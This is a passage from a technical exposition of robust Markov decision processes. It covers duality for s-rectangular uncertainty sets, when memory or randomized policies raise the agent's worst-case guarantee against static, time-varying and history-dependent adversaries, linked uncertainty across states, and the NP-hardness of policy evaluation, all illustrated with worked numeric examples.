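| 2 | The minimum over kernels moves inside the inequalities | The set is s-rectangular |
| 3 | The maximum over policies moves inside | The agent chooses separately in each state |
| 4 | Max and min change places | The set is convex, so Sion's theorem applies in each state |
| 5 | The minimum over kernels moves back outside | The set is s-rectangular |
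| 6 | The maximum over policies moves back outside | The agent chooses separately in each state |

The adversary may use a different kernel for each state inside the inequalities, but must use one kernel for all states outside them. The two are equivalent only if the adversary can always combine its choices for the separate states into a single member of $\mathcal{P}$, which s-rectangularity guarantees. The agent can always combine its choices this way, because a stationary policy can prescribe any mixture of actions in each state independently of the others. The inequality in line 3 is $v\ge Tv$, and its smallest solution is $v^*$, so the common value is $p_0\cdot v^*$.

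Grand-Clément traces this proof to Nilim and El Ghaoui and to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, and adds his own, which establishes the saddle point directly. It uses the rule that assigns to each pair $(\pi,P)$ all the pairs made up of a best response to $P$ and a best response to $\pi$. A saddle point is a pair that is among its own best responses. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists if the sets of best responses are closed, convex and nonempty and change with $(\pi,P)$ in a suitably continuous way. The optimal policies in the maze do not form a convex set, because they include the policy that always plays $a_1$. That policy is optimal only because it never enters room 2, where $a_1$ is a mistake. If one admits only policies that are optimal from every state, the best responses to $P$ are the policies that mix among the best actions in each state, and these form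 a convex set. The same restriction works for the adversary's best responses.

### Why memory cannot raise the guarantee

So far the agent has used only stationary policies. By weak duality, a policy with memory cannot guarantee more than the min-max value. Allowing memory does not raise that value, because in the min-max problem the agent chooses its policy knowing the kernel. By the strong duality just proved, a stationary policy already guarantees the min-max value.

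In each state, let $P^*$ attain the minimum in $\min_P\max_a q_P(a)$, with $v^*$ giving the value of the next state. This kernel completes the saddle point. Under $P^*$, no action in state $s$ has a value above $v^*(s)$, so even an agent that knew from the start that the kernel was $P^*$ could not earn more than $p_0\cdot v^*$. Remembering past states and actions gives the agent at most some evidence about the kernel, which cannot be worth more than knowing the kernel. The optimal stationary policy already secures $p_0\cdot v^*$ against every kernel in the set.

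Wang and colleagues found the same connection in the cases where they could show that the robust Bellman equation fails. There, the agent could learn something useful about the worst-case adversary by choosing its actions strategically.

### The linked example

The simplest case of linked choices is a symmetric version of the courier's problem, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses throughout. In state $s_0$, action $a_1$ leads to the good state $G$ with probability $p$, and $a_2$ leads there with probability $1-p$. Otherwise the agent goes to the bad state $B$. The reward is 1 in $G$ and 0 in $B$, and both states lead back to $s_0$. The adversary picks $p$ from $[0,1]$.

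If the agent plays $a_1$ with probability $x$, it reaches $G$ on each trip with probability $q=xp+(1-x)(1-p)$. As with the courier, the return is $\gamma q/(1-\gamma^2)$, or about $4.74\,q$ for $\gamma=0.9$.

| Policy | $p=0$ | $p=1/2$ | $p=1$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a_1$ | 0 | 2.37 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Always $a_2$ | 4.74 | 2.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin on every trip | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |

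A stationary deterministic policy plays the same action every time it visits $s_0$, so its worst-case return is 0. If the agent instead chooses between the two actions with a fair coin, $q=1/2$ for every $p$. If $p=1/2$, the agent reaches $G$ half the time under any policy, even one that uses memory. The fair coin and $p=1/2$ therefore form a saddle point with value 2.37. If the adversary could choose the two probabilities separately, it would set both to 0, and no policy could guarantee a return above 0.

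The agent must randomize, even though some deterministic policy is always optimal for a known kernel. Always playing $a_1$ is a best response to $p=1/2$, but that policy does far worse when $p=0$, so $p=1/2$ is not the adversary's best response to it. Similarly, every $p$ is a best response to the agent's coin flip, but only $p=1/2$ forms a saddle point with it. If the adversary committed to $p=0.6$, for example, the agent could play $a_1$ on every trip and earn 2.84.

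The kernel that completes the saddle point thus lies in the middle of the interval. The adversary needs this kernel only when it must commit first, because against a fixed stationary policy one of the endpoints is always at least as bad for the agent. If $p$ could only be 0 or 1, this kernel would be missing and memory would help.

Only stationary policies need a coin. An agent that alternates between $a_1$ and $a_2$ without randomizing guarantees 2.12. This is less than 2.37 because discounting gives the first trip in each pair more weight than the second. The agent can correct for this by keeping a total for each action of the discount factors of the trips on which it took that action, and always taking the action with the smaller total. For $\gamma=0.9$ the two totals become equal in the limit, so this deterministic rule guarantees 2.37. The guarantee relies on the adversary keeping the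 same $p$ on every trip.

As in the sa-rectangular case, memory can help when the kernel is not the worst one. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin on the first trip, and after that repeats its last action if it reached $G$ and switches if it reached $B$. From the second trip on, it plays $a_1$ with probability $p$, because it does so after $a_1$ led to $G$ or $a_2$ led to $B$, and each action has probability $p$ of that outcome. It therefore reaches $G$ with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is never below 1/2. This policy and the stationary coin both guarantee 2.37 and are both optimal by the max-min criterion, but if $p=0.8$ this policy returns 3.06, while the stationary coin still returns 2.37.

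### How many actions to mix, and in what proportions

The fair coin is optimal in this example because the two actions are symmetric. The courier should instead take the motorway with probability 5/8 and the back roads with probability 3/8. As $t$ rises, the chance of arriving on time rises at a rate of 0.3 on the motorway and falls at a rate of 0.5 on the back roads. Since $5/8\times 0.3=3/8\times 0.5$, the courier's overall chance of being on time does not depend on $t$.

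The same reasoning applies whenever a state depends linearly on a single unknown number. The value of each action is then a straight line in that number. An adversary that commits first chooses the point where the highest of these lines is lowest. If this point is inside the interval and no flat line passes through the minimum, a rising line and a falling line cross there, and the agent mixes the two actions so that their slopes cancel. If the point is at an end of the interval, a single action may be enough. The agent never needs to mix more than two actions, however many are available.

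Grand-Clément proves a general bound. Some optimal policy mixes at most $d+1$ actions in state $s$, where $d$ is the dimension of $\mathcal{P}_s$, the number of independent directions in which the adversary can vary the probabilities in that state. If $d=0$, the kernel is known in that state and one action suffices. The bound can be far too high, because an sa-rectangular set never requires mixing, even when its dimension is large.

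The proportions themselves can be awkward numbers. In another example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, the discount factor is 1/2, and the agent starts in $s_0$ and wants to reach $s_1$, where it stays and collects a reward of 1 at every step. Action $a_1$ leads to $s_1$ with probability $p$, and $a_2$ does so with probability $1-p$ and then pays an extra 1. If the move fails, the agent remains in $s_0$ and tries again. The adversary picks $p$ from $[0,1]$. For an agent that plays $a_1$ with probability $x$, the return is

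$$2\,\frac{xp+2(1-x)(1-p)}{1+xp+(1-x)(1-p)}.$$

For a fixed $x$, this expression is monotonic in $p$, so the worst case is at $p=0$ or $p=1$. The return is $4(1-x)/(2-x)$ for $p=0$ and $2x/(1+x)$ for $p=1$. The first falls as $x$ grows and the second rises, so the best $x$ makes them equal. This gives $x^2+2x-2=0$, so $x=\sqrt3-1\approx 0.73$.

This is the only optimal stationary policy. It guarantees about 0.845, compared with 0.667 for a fair coin and 0 for either action alone. At the saddle point, $p$ is also $\sqrt3-1$, and both actions have a value of about 0.845, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

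The optimal probability is irrational even though all the numbers that define this problem are rational. The square root appears because a failed move leaves the agent in $s_0$, so the value of an action depends on the value of $s_0$, which depends on the mixture. This makes the equation quadratic. In the courier example, by contrast, the courier returns to the depot whether the parcel is late or not, so the value of the depot does not affect the best proportions. Irrational probabilities are never needed for a known kernel, because a deterministic policy is optimal. They matter little in practice, since value iteration only approximates the optimum.

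### Computing the policy

Robust value iteration still works and converges at the same rate, but each update is harder because the algorithm must solve a max-min problem in every state instead of a separate minimization for each action. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem wrote these problems as linear or conic programs and used general-purpose solvers, which is practical only for small models.

Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, consider an adversary that can distort the estimated probabilities for every action in a state, as long as the distortions add up to no more than the state's budget. Swapping max and min makes the update easier to solve. The result of the update is the lowest level to which the adversary can push the values of all actions at once. To test a level, one can calculate the smallest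 distortion that brings each action's value down to it, and check whether the sum is within the budget.

Suppose two actions succeed with estimated probabilities 0.8 and 0.7, success gives a reward of 1, and the adversary can lower the two probabilities by 0.3 in total. The adversary can lower both to 0.6, so the agent cannot guarantee an expected reward above 0.6. The agent can guarantee 0.6 by choosing between the actions with a fair coin, because its average chance of success is then 0.75 and the adversary can lower that by at most 0.15. Under an sa-rectangular model that allowed a reduction of 0.3 for each action separately, the agent could guarantee only 0.5.

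Ho and colleagues developed fast methods for several common ways of measuring distortion. These methods are several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than the algorithms for known kernels. According to their survey of earlier work, a 2021 method by Derman and colleagues is almost as fast as solving an ordinary decision process, but it lets the adversary replace probabilities with numbers that may be negative or not add up to 1. This extra freedom can make the resulting policies too cautious.

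Writing the whole problem as a single convex program is harder, because $(Tv)(s)$ is in general neither convex nor concave in $v$. Grand-Clément and Petrik found a convex formulation, but Ho and colleagues point out that its coefficients are exponentially large, so it is not yet an efficient way to compute a policy.

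## What each side remembers

If the adversary is static and its set is not convex, memory can raise the agent's guarantee, because what the agent learns on one trip still holds on the next. In the linked example with $\gamma=0.9$, suppose that $p$ can only be 0 or 1. An agent that tosses a fair coin on the first trip can infer $p$ from the outcome and reach $G$ on every later trip. This guarantees 4.29, while no stationary policy guarantees more than 2.37. If the adversary can change $p$ between trips, the same policy guarantees only 0.45. The adversary knows that the agent will keep playing whichever action worked under the old $p$, so it can send the agent to $B$ on every later trip by switching $p$ once after the first trip, even without seeing that trip's outcome.

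### Nine pairings and their order

The agent's policy can be stationary, Markov or history-dependent, and the adversary can be static, time-varying or history-dependent. Wang and colleagues analyzed all nine pairings for s-rectangular sets. In each state $s$, the adversary picks an element of $\mathcal{P}_s$ before the agent draws its action. A static adversary picks the same element at every visit to $s$. A time-varying adversary's pick can depend on the time step, and a history-dependent adversary's pick can depend on all past states and actions as well.

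Write $\mathcal{K}_S\subset\mathcal{K}_M\subset\mathcal{K}_H$ for the three classes of adversary, and let

$$V(\Pi,\mathcal{K})=\sup_{\pi\in\Pi}\ \inf_{\kappa\in\mathcal{K}}R(\pi,\kappa).$$

The inclusion of the classes puts the nine values in order:

$$V(\Pi_S,\mathcal{K})\le V(\Pi_M,\mathcal{K})\le V(\Pi_H,\mathcal{K}),\qquad V(\Pi,\mathcal{K}_H)\le V(\Pi,\mathcal{K}_M)\le V(\Pi,\mathcal{K}_S).$$

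The smallest of the nine values is therefore $V(\Pi_S,\mathcal{K}_H)$, where a stationary agent faces an adversary that remembers the full history. The largest is $V(\Pi_H,\mathcal{K}_S)$, the max-min value against a static adversary. For each pairing, the question is whether the value equals $p_0\cdot v^*$, where $v^*$ is the fixed point of the robust Bellman operator. If the agent cannot randomize, the maximum in that operator is taken over single actions rather than mixtures, so $v^*$ can be lower.

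### A floor under all nine values

Let $\pi^*$ be the stationary policy that attains the maximum in $(Tv^*)(s)$ in every state. Suppose play has reached $s$ after some history. Whatever the adversary picks from $\mathcal{P}_s$, the expected value of the next reward plus $\gamma v^*$ at the next state is at least $v^*(s)$, because $\pi^*$ secures that much against the worst element of $\mathcal{P}_s$. Repeating this for $H$ steps and letting $H$ grow shows that $\pi^*$ guarantees $p_0\cdot v^*$. The bound at each step doesn't depend on how the adversary chose, so the guarantee holds even against a history-dependent adversary.

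None of the nine values can therefore lie below $p_0\cdot v^*$. In any pairing where the value is exactly $p_0\cdot v^*$, the policy $\pi^*$ is optimal and the agent needs neither memory nor a clock. If a stationary rule falls short of the maximum in the Bellman equation by at most $\eta$ in every state, its guarantee is still within $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimum. For $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 0.01 per state lowers the guarantee by at most 0.1.

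What remains is to find out when the adversary can hold the agent down to $p_0\cdot v^*$.

### An adversary that remembers at least as much as the agent

In six of the nine pairings, the adversary can always hold the agent to $v^*(s)$ or less, whether or not $\mathcal{P}_s$ is convex. After a history that ends in $s$, the agent's policy prescribes some mixture $x$ of actions. An adversary that knows $x$ can pick the element of $\mathcal{P}_s$ that is worst for $x$. The best mixture is worth $v^*(s)$ in its worst case, so the step is worth at most $v^*(s)$ for any $x$.

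To carry out this plan, the adversary must know $x$, so it must remember whatever $x$ depends on. If the policy is stationary, $x$ depends only on the state, and a static adversary can respond correctly at every visit. If the policy is Markov, the adversary must also know the time step. If the policy uses the whole history, the adversary needs the history too. This settles the three pairings in which both sides remember the same amount. In three others, the adversary remembers more than the agent. This extra memory cannot raise the value, and the lower bound keeps the value from falling.

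Convexity plays no part because an adversary that already knows the mixture gains nothing from averaging its own choices.

### An agent with memory against an adversary with a clock

When a history-dependent agent faces a time-varying adversary, the adversary can no longer work out $x$, because $x$ depends on a history that it may not use. It can still calculate the average mixture over all histories that lead to $s$ at time $t$:

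$$\Delta_t(a\mid s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_t(a\mid h_t)\ \big|\ s_t=s\big].$$

Suppose the adversary picks the element of $\mathcal{P}_s$ that is worst for the agent's average mixture, $\Delta_t(\cdot\mid s)$. The same distributions then apply after every history that ends in $s$ at time $t$. The value of the step is linear in the agent's mixture, so its average over these histories equals its value if the agent had played $\Delta_t(\cdot\mid s)$ after each of them. This value is at most $v^*(s)$, because $\Delta_t(\cdot\mid s)$ is itself a mixture of actions.

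The probability of each history depends on what the adversary did earlier, so the adversary cannot calculate all the averages at once. It has to choose its response at time 0, use that to calculate the averages for time 1, and so on. After enough steps, discounting makes the remaining steps negligible. For example, against the agent that tried to learn $p$, the adversary sets $p=1$ on the first trip. The agent's average mixture on the second trip then puts probability 1 on $a_1$, so the adversary sets $p=0$.

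Li and Shapiro (2023) proved a weaker version of this result earlier, in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*. They showed for finite horizons that a Markov policy is optimal in this pairing if max and min can be swapped. The averaging argument makes that condition unnecessary, provided the agent may randomize. The argument does not cover an agent restricted to single actions, because the average of several deterministic choices is usually not deterministic.

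### When all nine values coincide

Now suppose that $v^*$ also solves the Bellman equation with max and min swapped. The set then contains a kernel $P^*$, like the one in the earlier duality proofs, under which no policy, with or without memory, has a value above $p_0\cdot v^*$. A static adversary can choose $P^*$, so even the largest of the nine values is at most $p_0\cdot v^*$. Since the smallest is at least $p_0\cdot v^*$, all nine are equal. The pair $(\pi^*,P^*)$ is a saddle point in every pairing, so the min-max values also equal $p_0\cdot v^*$.

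This covers sa-rectangular sets, with or without randomization, and closed convex s-rectangular sets if the agent may randomize. If the sets are not closed, nearly worst-case choices work equally well.

The table shows when the Bellman value is correct for an s-rectangular set. "Swap" means that exchanging max and min in the Bellman equation does not change its solution.

| Agent's policy | Static adversary | Time-varying adversary | History-dependent adversary |
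|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | Always | Always | Always |
| Markov | If swap | Always | Always |
| History-dependent | If swap | If swap, or if the agent may randomize | Always |

If a condition listed in the table fails, the value can be higher than $p_0\cdot v^*$. Against a static adversary with a non-convex set, a clock and no other memory can be enough to raise the value. Suppose an agent tries one of two keys at each step until a box opens and pays 1, the adversary has chosen which key fits, and $\gamma=0.9$. The best stationary policy picks a key with a fair coin each time and guarantees 0.909. A Markov policy that tries the first key with probability 1/3 at the first step, with certainty at the second step, and then switches to the second key guarantees 0.933.

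Wang and colleagues also noticed a mismatch in the literature on robust reinforcement learning, in which programs learn policies from data or simulation. Many papers assume a static adversary but justify the Bellman equation by citing Iyengar, whose main model has a time-varying adversary. This is harmless for sa-rectangular sets, because all nine values are equal, but it can be a mistake for other sets.

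### Memory in place of a coin

Some agents are not allowed to randomize. For example, a doctor who chose between two treatments at random would often break the law or professional rules. Such an agent can benefit from memory even if the adversary's set is convex.

An example from Wang and colleagues shows why. The agent starts in $I_0$, and chance moves it to $I_1$ or $I_2$ with probability 1/2 each. Both lead to the state $I$, where the agent chooses between $a_1$ and $a_2$. One action leads to $G$, with reward 1, and the other to $B$, with reward $-1$. From either state the agent returns to $I$ and chooses again. The adversary chooses the probability $\alpha$, from 0 to 1, that $a_1$ leads to $B$ and $a_2$ to $G$ rather than the reverse. All other rewards are 0.

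The Bellman equation for single actions assumes that the adversary knows the action and makes it fail. The agent then collects $-1$ at times 3, 5, 7 and so on, so the value from the start is

$$-\gamma^3-\gamma^5-\gamma^7-\dots=-\frac{\gamma^3}{1-\gamma^2},$$

which is $-3.84$ for $\gamma=0.9$. An agent that could toss a fair coin in $I$ would guarantee 0.

A deterministic policy can still use the random start, which sends the agent through $I_1$ or $I_2$ with equal probability. Suppose the agent always plays $a_1$ if it passed through $I_1$ and always plays $a_2$ if it passed through $I_2$. A time-varying adversary cannot use the history, so from its perspective the agent is equally likely to play either action at every visit, and the expected reward is 0 whatever $\alpha$ is at that moment. The states $I_1$ and $I_2$ do not themselves affect rewards or later transitions. They are useful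 only because the agent remembers which one it saw and the adversary cannot react to it.

| Deterministic agent | Static adversary | Time-varying adversary | History-dependent adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | −3.84 | −3.84 | −3.84 |
| Markov | 0 | −3.84 | −3.84 |
| History-dependent | 0 | 0 | −3.84 |

A history-dependent adversary knows which of the two states came up, so it predicts the action and makes it fail. A Markov agent cannot use the early coin toss, but it can choose its action based on the time step. Alternating between the actions guarantees $-0.40$ against a static adversary, and balancing the discounted weight on each action raises this to 0, as in the linked example. A time-varying adversary can also use the time step, and it defeats both rules. No entry can exceed 0, because the adversary can always set $\alpha=1/2$.

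Using irrelevant history in place of a random draw may not satisfy people who forbade randomization. A doctor who chose treatments according to an irrelevant entry in the patient's file would be following a deterministic rule, but the objections to choosing them by lot would apply equally.

### What the adversary sees before it moves

So far the adversary's choices in different states have been independent. If an uncertainty set links them, it also matters whether the adversary sees the current state before it chooses a kernel. In a variant of an example in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, an agent moves between two rooms, has no choices to make, and earns 1 whenever it stays in the same room. Each kernel in the set sends the agent to room 1 with a probability $\lambda$ that is the same from both rooms. The agent starts in each room with probability 1/2, and $\gamma=0.9$.

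An adversary that sees the room and can choose a new $\lambda$ at each step always sends the agent to the other room, so the return is 0. If the adversary must fix the whole sequence of kernels in advance, it doesn't know where the agent is at the first step, and the agent stays put with probability 1/2. By choosing $\lambda=1$ for that step, the adversary ensures that the agent is in room 1 afterwards and can then make it switch rooms at every later step. The return is 0.5. An adversary that must use the same $\lambda$ at every step can do no better than $\lambda=1/2$, which gives a return of 5.

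Li and Shapiro use "game formulation" for the model in which nature chooses after seeing the state, and "static formulation" for the model in which it fixes all the kernels beforehand. Their static formulation allows a different kernel at every stage, so it corresponds to a time-varying adversary, not a static one. In the rooms example, the game formulation gives 0 and the static formulation gives 0.5.

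They agree if, for every policy of the agent, a single kernel is worst in all states. The rooms example has no such kernel, because the worst choice is $\lambda=0$ in room 1 and $\lambda=1$ in room 2. An s-rectangular set always has one, because nature can combine its worst choice for each state into one member of the set. Nature then gains nothing by seeing the state before choosing, since it could have chosen in advance what to do in each state.

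This agreement does not imply strong duality. Suppose the agent chooses once between two actions, which cost 1 with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and nature may choose $p$ between 0 and 1/4 or between 3/4 and 1. If the agent commits first, it picks each action with probability 1/2, and its expected cost is 1/2. If nature commits first, the agent takes the action with the lower expected cost, which is at most 1/4. Both formulations give the same two values. The gap between them arises because nature cannot choose $p$ between 1/4 and 3/4.

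Grand-Clément shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that if the adversary may choose a new kernel at every step after seeing the state, links between states have no effect. Any uncertainty set then gives the same values as its s-rectangular extension, which contains every combination of the choices available in the separate states. If the adversary also sees the action, links between actions have no effect either, and the set can be treated as sa-rectangular. Such links therefore restrict the adversary only if it must choose before seeing the state or the action, or must keep the kernel it chose.

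If the adversary sees past states and actions but not the current state, it has to act on a belief about where the agent is. The agent may then need to keep track of time. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent starts in $s_0$ or $s_1$ with equal probability and earns 1 if it gets from $s_0$ to $G$. Under one kernel, $a_1$ takes the agent from $s_0$ to $G$ and $a_2$ does not, and an agent in $s_1$ cannot earn the reward. Under the other, $a_2$ takes the agent from $s_0$ to $G$ and $a_1$ does not, but an agent in $s_1$ moves to $s_0$ and can then try to reach $G$.

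At the start, the adversary does not know whether the agent is in $s_0$ or $s_1$. If the agent played both actions with equal probability, the adversary would choose the first kernel, because the second gives an agent in $s_1$ another chance. The agent therefore plays $a_1$, the action that works under the first kernel, more often. With $\gamma=1/2$, its best policy plays $a_1$ with probability 5/8 at time 0 and 1/2 at time 1, which guarantees a value of 5/16. A stationary policy must use the same probability at both times and can guarantee at most 3/10. A time-dependent policy does better here because the adversary can work out which state the agent is in by time 1.

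### Shapley's stochastic games

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, half a century before most of the work on robust decision processes. Two players with opposite interests choose actions in each state, and their choices together determine the payoff and the probabilities of the next state. When future payoffs are discounted, both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state.

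A convex s-rectangular problem is a game of this kind in which both sides move at the same time. The adversary sees the state but not the action, and chooses an element of $\mathcal{P}_s$. Shapley's players may randomize, whereas the adversary in a robust problem picks a single kernel. This makes no difference when the set is convex, because choosing randomly among kernels, afresh at each visit, has the same effect as using their average, which belongs to the set. If $p$ can only be 0 or 1 in the linked example, the set does not contain the average. An adversary that could toss a fair coin before every trip would in effect play $p=1/2$, and the agent would have nothing to learn.

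An sa-rectangular problem corresponds to a game in which the agent and the adversary take turns. The agent moves from $s$ to an intermediate state $(s,a)$, and the adversary, which sees the action, picks a distribution from $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$. Each step of the decision process takes two moves in the game, so the discount factor per move is $\sqrt{\gamma}$, with the rewards rescaled to match. Neither player needs to randomize, because each knows the current position when it moves.

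The players in a stochastic game also know more than the two sides of a robust problem. They see each other's past moves, so the agent would know which kernels the adversary had chosen, and the adversary may react to the history. In these two discounted cases, the extra knowledge doesn't help either side, because both can play optimally using only the current position.

### Which adversary suits which problem

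A static adversary fits an environment that is unknown but fixed, such as a machine whose real behaviour differs from its simulator in some constant way. The agent can learn about such an environment, and if the set is not convex or the agent is not allowed to randomize, a stationary policy can have a weaker guarantee than the best attainable one. A time-varying adversary fits an environment that drifts for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a shop where the distribution of demand changes from day to day.

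Modeling hidden variables requires a history-dependent adversary. Suppose a patient has an unrecorded condition that earlier treatments can alter, and each form of the condition has its own kernel in the set. The recorded history then gives information about the condition, so the probabilities of the next recorded state depend on that history. The policy $\pi^*$ still guarantees $p_0\cdot v^*$, because every kernel in the set gives it a value of at least $v^*(s)$ at each step.

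Wang and colleagues give advertising auctions as another example. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and bidding one's true value is never a mistake. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so rivals have reason to study how others have bid before. A bidding program trained in second-price auctions and then used in first-price ones therefore faces an environment that reacts to its history. A full model of how the rivals learn may be too complex to solve, but a history-dependent adversary can replace it if the uncertainty set is large enough to contain their reactions.

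For an s-rectangular set, a stationary policy has the same worst case against all three adversaries. Someone who has already decided to use such a policy can therefore protect against drift and hidden variables without accepting a worse guarantee, as long as the probabilities stay within the set.

### Requests that react to the stock

Customers may respond to what a shop has left, so its past sales affect future demand. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary*, study a firm that allocates limited stock over $H$ periods. In each period the adversary sees the stock $s$ and picks a type of request $b$ from an admissible list. The firm sees the request and then chooses an allocation $a$. Both sides may remember everything. Let $s'$ be the stock left for the next period. The value with periods $h$ to $H$ still to come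 satisfies

$$V_h(s)=\min_{b}\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{revenue in period }h+V_{h+1}(s')\ \big|\ s,b,a\big],\qquad V_{H+1}=0.$$

The minimum comes first because the firm sees the request before responding. Choosing a best $b$ for every stock level and a best $a$ for every request gives a deterministic Markov pair, which is a saddle point even among history-dependent policies. The choices may depend on the period because the horizon is finite.

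In robust decision process terms, the firm's action is a plan that lists an allocation for every possible request, and the same distribution over requests applies to every plan. The uncertainty set is therefore s-rectangular, but the firm does not need to randomize, because the plan with the best allocation for each request is optimal under any distribution. With ten products in stock and six types of request, there are 1,024 possible assortments for each type and about $10^{18}$ plans for a single stock level, which is too many to list. The recursion avoids listing them by treating each request separately.

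An adversary can do much more harm if it sees the stock. Suppose a shop has one item left, equally likely to be red or blue, and sells it for 1 if the final customer wants that colour. If the adversary sees the item, it sends a customer who wants the other colour, and the shop earns nothing. Otherwise, it can only guess, and the shop earns 1/2 on average.

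## Uncertainty that links different states

One unknown quantity often affects several states. A courier who works from two depots may not know how often it will rain, and rain slows traffic near both. A doctor may not know how fast a disease progresses, and the same rate governs the moves from early to middle stage and from middle to late. The transition probabilities in one state then restrict those in another, so the set of possible kernels is not a product over states. These links constrain the adversary only if it must keep the same kernel or choose it before seeing the state, so we assume a static adversary.

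With a linked set, the kernel that combines the worst probabilities for each state may lie outside $\mathcal{P}$. This restricts the adversary only when its aims in different states conflict. If rain delays parcels at both depots, for example, the worst case is the wettest climate in the set, wherever the courier is.

The robust Bellman operator $T$ ignores such conflicts, so it is the same for $\mathcal{P}$ and its s-rectangular extension, which drops the links between states. A stationary policy that attains the maxima in $Tv^*$ still guarantees $p_0\cdot v^*$. But another policy may now guarantee more, and it may need memory to do so.

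### A convex set for which memory helps

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem gave an example with six states in which the only optimal policy depends on the history. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang adapted it in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) to show that strong duality can fail. A variant with the same returns uses three tosses of one coin, which lands heads with an unknown probability $\xi$ between 0 and 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the first toss is heads and the second is tails. Before the third toss it bets on heads or tails, and it receives another reward of 1 if it is right. The discount factor is 1/2, and the first reward comes at step 2 and the second at step 4. The agent is in the same state when it bets, however the earlier tosses landed.

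If the agent bets on heads with probability $\beta$, its return is

$$\frac14\,\xi(1-\xi)+\frac1{16}\big(\beta\xi+(1-\beta)(1-\xi)\big).$$

The return is concave in $\xi$, so the worst case is $\xi=0$ or $\xi=1$, where it equals $(1-\beta)/16$ or $\beta/16$. The best memoryless policy therefore makes each bet with probability 1/2 and guarantees a return of 1/32.

An agent with memory can bet on whatever the first toss showed. It is then right with probability $\xi^2+(1-\xi)^2=1-2\xi(1-\xi)$, and its return is $1/16+\xi(1-\xi)/8$. This is at least 1/16, twice the most a memoryless policy can guarantee. No policy can guarantee more than 1/16, because the first payment is impossible if $\xi=1$ and the second is worth at most 1/16.

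The set of kernels is convex, since $\xi$ can be any number from 0 to 1. A fair coin would make the third toss unpredictable and remembering the first useless, but it would also give the agent a 1/4 chance of collecting the first payment, and the total return would be 3/32. An adversary with an s-rectangular set could use a fair coin only for the third toss and a coin that never lands heads for the first. That would limit every agent's return to 1/32, the value that the Bellman equation gives.

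If the agent starts just before the third toss, memory is useless and betting at random is the only optimal policy. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that in the original example, too, the only optimal policy is history-dependent for one starting state and stationary for another.

### The best policy can depend on the start

When the uncertainty set is convex and s-rectangular, a single policy is optimal for every starting distribution. Grand-Clément shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that this can fail when just two states share a parameter $p$, which the adversary picks from $[0,1]$. Let $\gamma=0$, so that only the first reward counts. In $s_0$, action $a_1$ gives a reward of $1$ with probability $1-p$ and $0$ otherwise, while $a_2$ always gives $-1$. In $s_1$, action $a_1$ always gives $0$, while $a_2$ gives $1$ with probability $p$ and $-1$ otherwise.

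The agent should always play $a_1$ in $s_0$. The table compares two ways of playing in $s_1$ by their worst-case returns.

| Policy in $s_1$ | Start in $s_0$ | Start in $s_1$ | Start in either with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 0 | −1/2 | 1/4 |

An agent that is sure to start in $s_1$ must avoid $a_2$, because the adversary would answer any use of it with $p=0$. If the start is random, the two states hedge each other. A high $p$ hurts in $s_0$ but makes $a_2$ profitable in $s_1$. With the fair coin the expected return is

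$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12(2p-1)=\tfrac14,$$

whatever $p$ is. This mixture is the only optimal one for the random start, and it is not optimal for a certain start in $s_1$. So no policy is optimal for both, and memory can't help because there is no past to remember when the agent makes its only relevant choice.

For single starting states, however, some history-dependent policy is optimal from every one of them, because it can use the starting state to select the best policy for that state. A stationary policy can't do this, since its choices depend only on the current state. Grand-Clément and colleagues give an example with $\gamma=1/4$. From $a$, the agent moves to $b$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to a state with a reward of 1/2 at every step. In $b$, action $a_2$ leads with probability $p$ to a state with a reward of 1 at every step and otherwise to one with a reward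 of $-1$ at every step. Action $a_1$ reverses these probabilities.

A stationary policy is optimal from each of the two states, but the two policies differ. An agent that starts in $b$ should toss a fair coin there, which guarantees 0, whereas always playing $a_2$ guarantees only $-1/3$. An agent that starts in $a$ should always play $a_2$ in $b$, which guarantees $7/96$, or about 0.073, whereas the coin guarantees only 0. This is because the agent is likely to reach $b$ only if $p$ is large, and $a_2$ is the better action in that case.

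### Evaluating one policy can be hard

When the set is s-rectangular, the worst-case return of a stationary policy can be found by solving an ordinary decision process in which the adversary chooses the actions. For general convex sets the calculation is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a proof adapted from Goh and colleagues, who reduce a well-known graph problem to policy evaluation.

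The puzzle is to decide whether a directed graph with $n$ vertices has a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a route that follows the arrows, visits every vertex exactly once and ends where it began. The vertices become the states, and the agent has only one action. It starts in $s_0$ and earns 1 whenever it is there. The adversary picks the probabilities of moving along the arrows, but the probabilities of moving into each vertex must add up to 1, just as the probabilities of moving out of it do. This extra condition links the states. The allowed probabilities form a convex set that can be described by a short list of linear equations and inequalities.

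Let $\tau$ be the number of steps until the agent first returns to $s_0$. After each return the process starts afresh, so the return satisfies $R=1+\mathbb{E}[\gamma^\tau]\,R$, and therefore

$$R=\frac{1}{1-\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{\mathbb{E}[\tau]}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}}.$$

The first inequality holds because $\gamma^t$ is a convex function of $t$. The second holds because the extra condition makes the process spend equal time, in the long run, in all the vertices it keeps visiting. The average time between visits to $s_0$ is then the number of those vertices, which is at most $n$.

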